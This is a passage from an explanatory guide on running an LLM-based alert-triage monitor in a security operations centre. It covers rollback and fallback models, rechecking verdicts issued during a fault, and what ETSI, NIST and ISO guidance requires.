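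Badagi and colleagues would also block a new model until it reaches the baseline again. This works only while the old model is available. If every candidate fails this check on day 40, the team can work on the prompt for another week or two, but it can't keep the old model past day 90. It then has to decide how much authority to give the best candidate. If the candidate fails only on malicious attachments, it could still close alerts about other mail. Every email with an attachment would go through a sandbox, and the team would need other evidence before closing its alert. If the candidate fails everywhere, the team could allow it only to add alarms.

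### Roll back when the old model is gone

A rollback should restore a complete configuration record. Restoring only the old prompt would combine it with a model, parser or schema that the team may never have tested with it. Software that reads the verdicts has to accept the old labels again, and agents should restart any unfinished investigations. The rollback doesn't remove lessons or trusted senders that people added while the faulty version was running, so someone has to review those separately.

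On day 91, record 41 no longer works because its model is gone. The operator therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same provider, such as an open-weight model on its own machines, alongside conventional detectors. The fallback needs its own record, and the operator needs to run the suite on it regularly and rehearse switching to it. The NIST profile's preliminary draft also calls for backup plans but doesn't prescribe how to build them.

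The fallback may be worse than the main monitor when that monitor is healthy, but better when it is faulty. With 20 attacks a day, a healthy monitor with 95% recall misses one, a fallback with 85% recall misses three, and a faulty monitor with 70% recall misses six. Switching helps once the fault has pushed the main monitor's recall below 85%. The operator can't measure live recall quickly enough to make this decision, but can compare the two monitors on the 100 attacks in the daily check set. If the fault affects only one class of attack, only that class needs to move to the fallback.

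If no tested LLM is available, the conventional detectors keep running, but no LLM closes alerts automatically. This creates a backlog that analysts can't clear, so they read the most dangerous types of alert first.

### Recheck the verdicts issued during the fault

Attacks that the monitor has already dismissed stay dismissed after the operator stops the fault. The operator first estimates when the fault began, using the last normal result from the daily check set and the record number on each verdict. If the start is uncertain, the earlier date is safer.

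Suppose a fault cut the monitor's recall from its usual 95% to 70% for nine days, during which there were 180 attacks. The monitor dismissed about 88,000 alerts, including 54 attacks. People would need over 7,000 hours to read them all, but the restored monitor or a tested replacement can judge them again for about $1,300. At 95% recall, it would miss about 9 of the 180 attacks. If the faulty monitor missed those 9 too, the rerun would find the other 45. With a 2% false-positive rate, the rerun could also flag up to 1,760 harmless alerts, so analysts might need 150 hours to sort the results. They should start with the class of attack that the fault affected and with alerts about accounts or machines that still show suspicious activity.

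This rerun should use current threat intelligence, because its purpose is to find attacks and not to explain the original verdicts.

The team can look back only as far as its stored evidence goes. Anthropic published its full explanation of the 2025 server faults 43 days after the earliest one began. A SOC that kept evidence for only 30 days would by then have lost the first 13 days. The team may also need to review alerts that the faulty monitor did flag, since a misleading summary could have led an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

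### What official guidance asks

The most specific official text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard known as EN 304 223. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| Subject | What the standard says | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Track, authenticate, version and secure AI assets | Shall |
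| Audit trail | Cover the management of models, datasets and prompts | Shall |
| Prompt changes | Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration | Should |
| New models | Run evaluations again on released models before using them | Shall |
| Major updates | Treat them as a new version and repeat the security tests | Should |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Shall |
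| Rollback | Be able to restore a known good state | Should |
| Supplier support | Offer customers preview access and versioned APIs | Should |

Some of these provisions apply to developers and others to the organisations that operate a system. A SOC that writes its own prompt and tools probably counts as both, because the standard's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts an AI system. The standard sets no minimum recall, number of test cases or time limit for a rollback, so a SOC has to choose its own.

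According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on guidelines by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart CISA, and on a UK government code of practice. ETSI lists the NCSC guidelines as a reference for its provisions on asset tracking, supply chains, documentation and testing.

NIST's work is less advanced. Its January 2026 draft outline includes a baseline configuration and an analysis of each change's impact, and says that organisations aren't expected to deploy models that fail their own quality metrics. It lists change control and restrictions on who may make changes only as candidates for inclusion. NIST planned a separate volume on generative AI and intended to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, it renamed the project after an executive order directed US agencies to write "Super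 Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no draft after January's.

NIST's cybersecurity profile is closer to a SOC's work because it covers AI used for defence. Its preliminary draft proposes human checks, confidence thresholds and a named person responsible for automated actions such as blocking. NIST has renamed the profile, and its page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

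ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security and is not specific to AI. A SOC certified to it probably already has a change procedure, which it can extend to cover prompts, models and reference data.

None of these texts is a law that binds every SOC. In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim that it meets the standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes the NIST profile as voluntary, and NIST says that organisations may use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. US federal agencies have less freedom, because federal rules already require them to apply the general SP 800-53 controls that the overlays build on.

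A contract can make any of these texts binding on a supplier, and a SOC may have separate duties under privacy law, industry rules or the EU's AI Act. ETSI notes that an organisation operating an AI system can count as a "deployer" under that Act, and as a "provider" if it changes the system. A SOC in the EU should therefore check its legal role before adapting a bought monitor.
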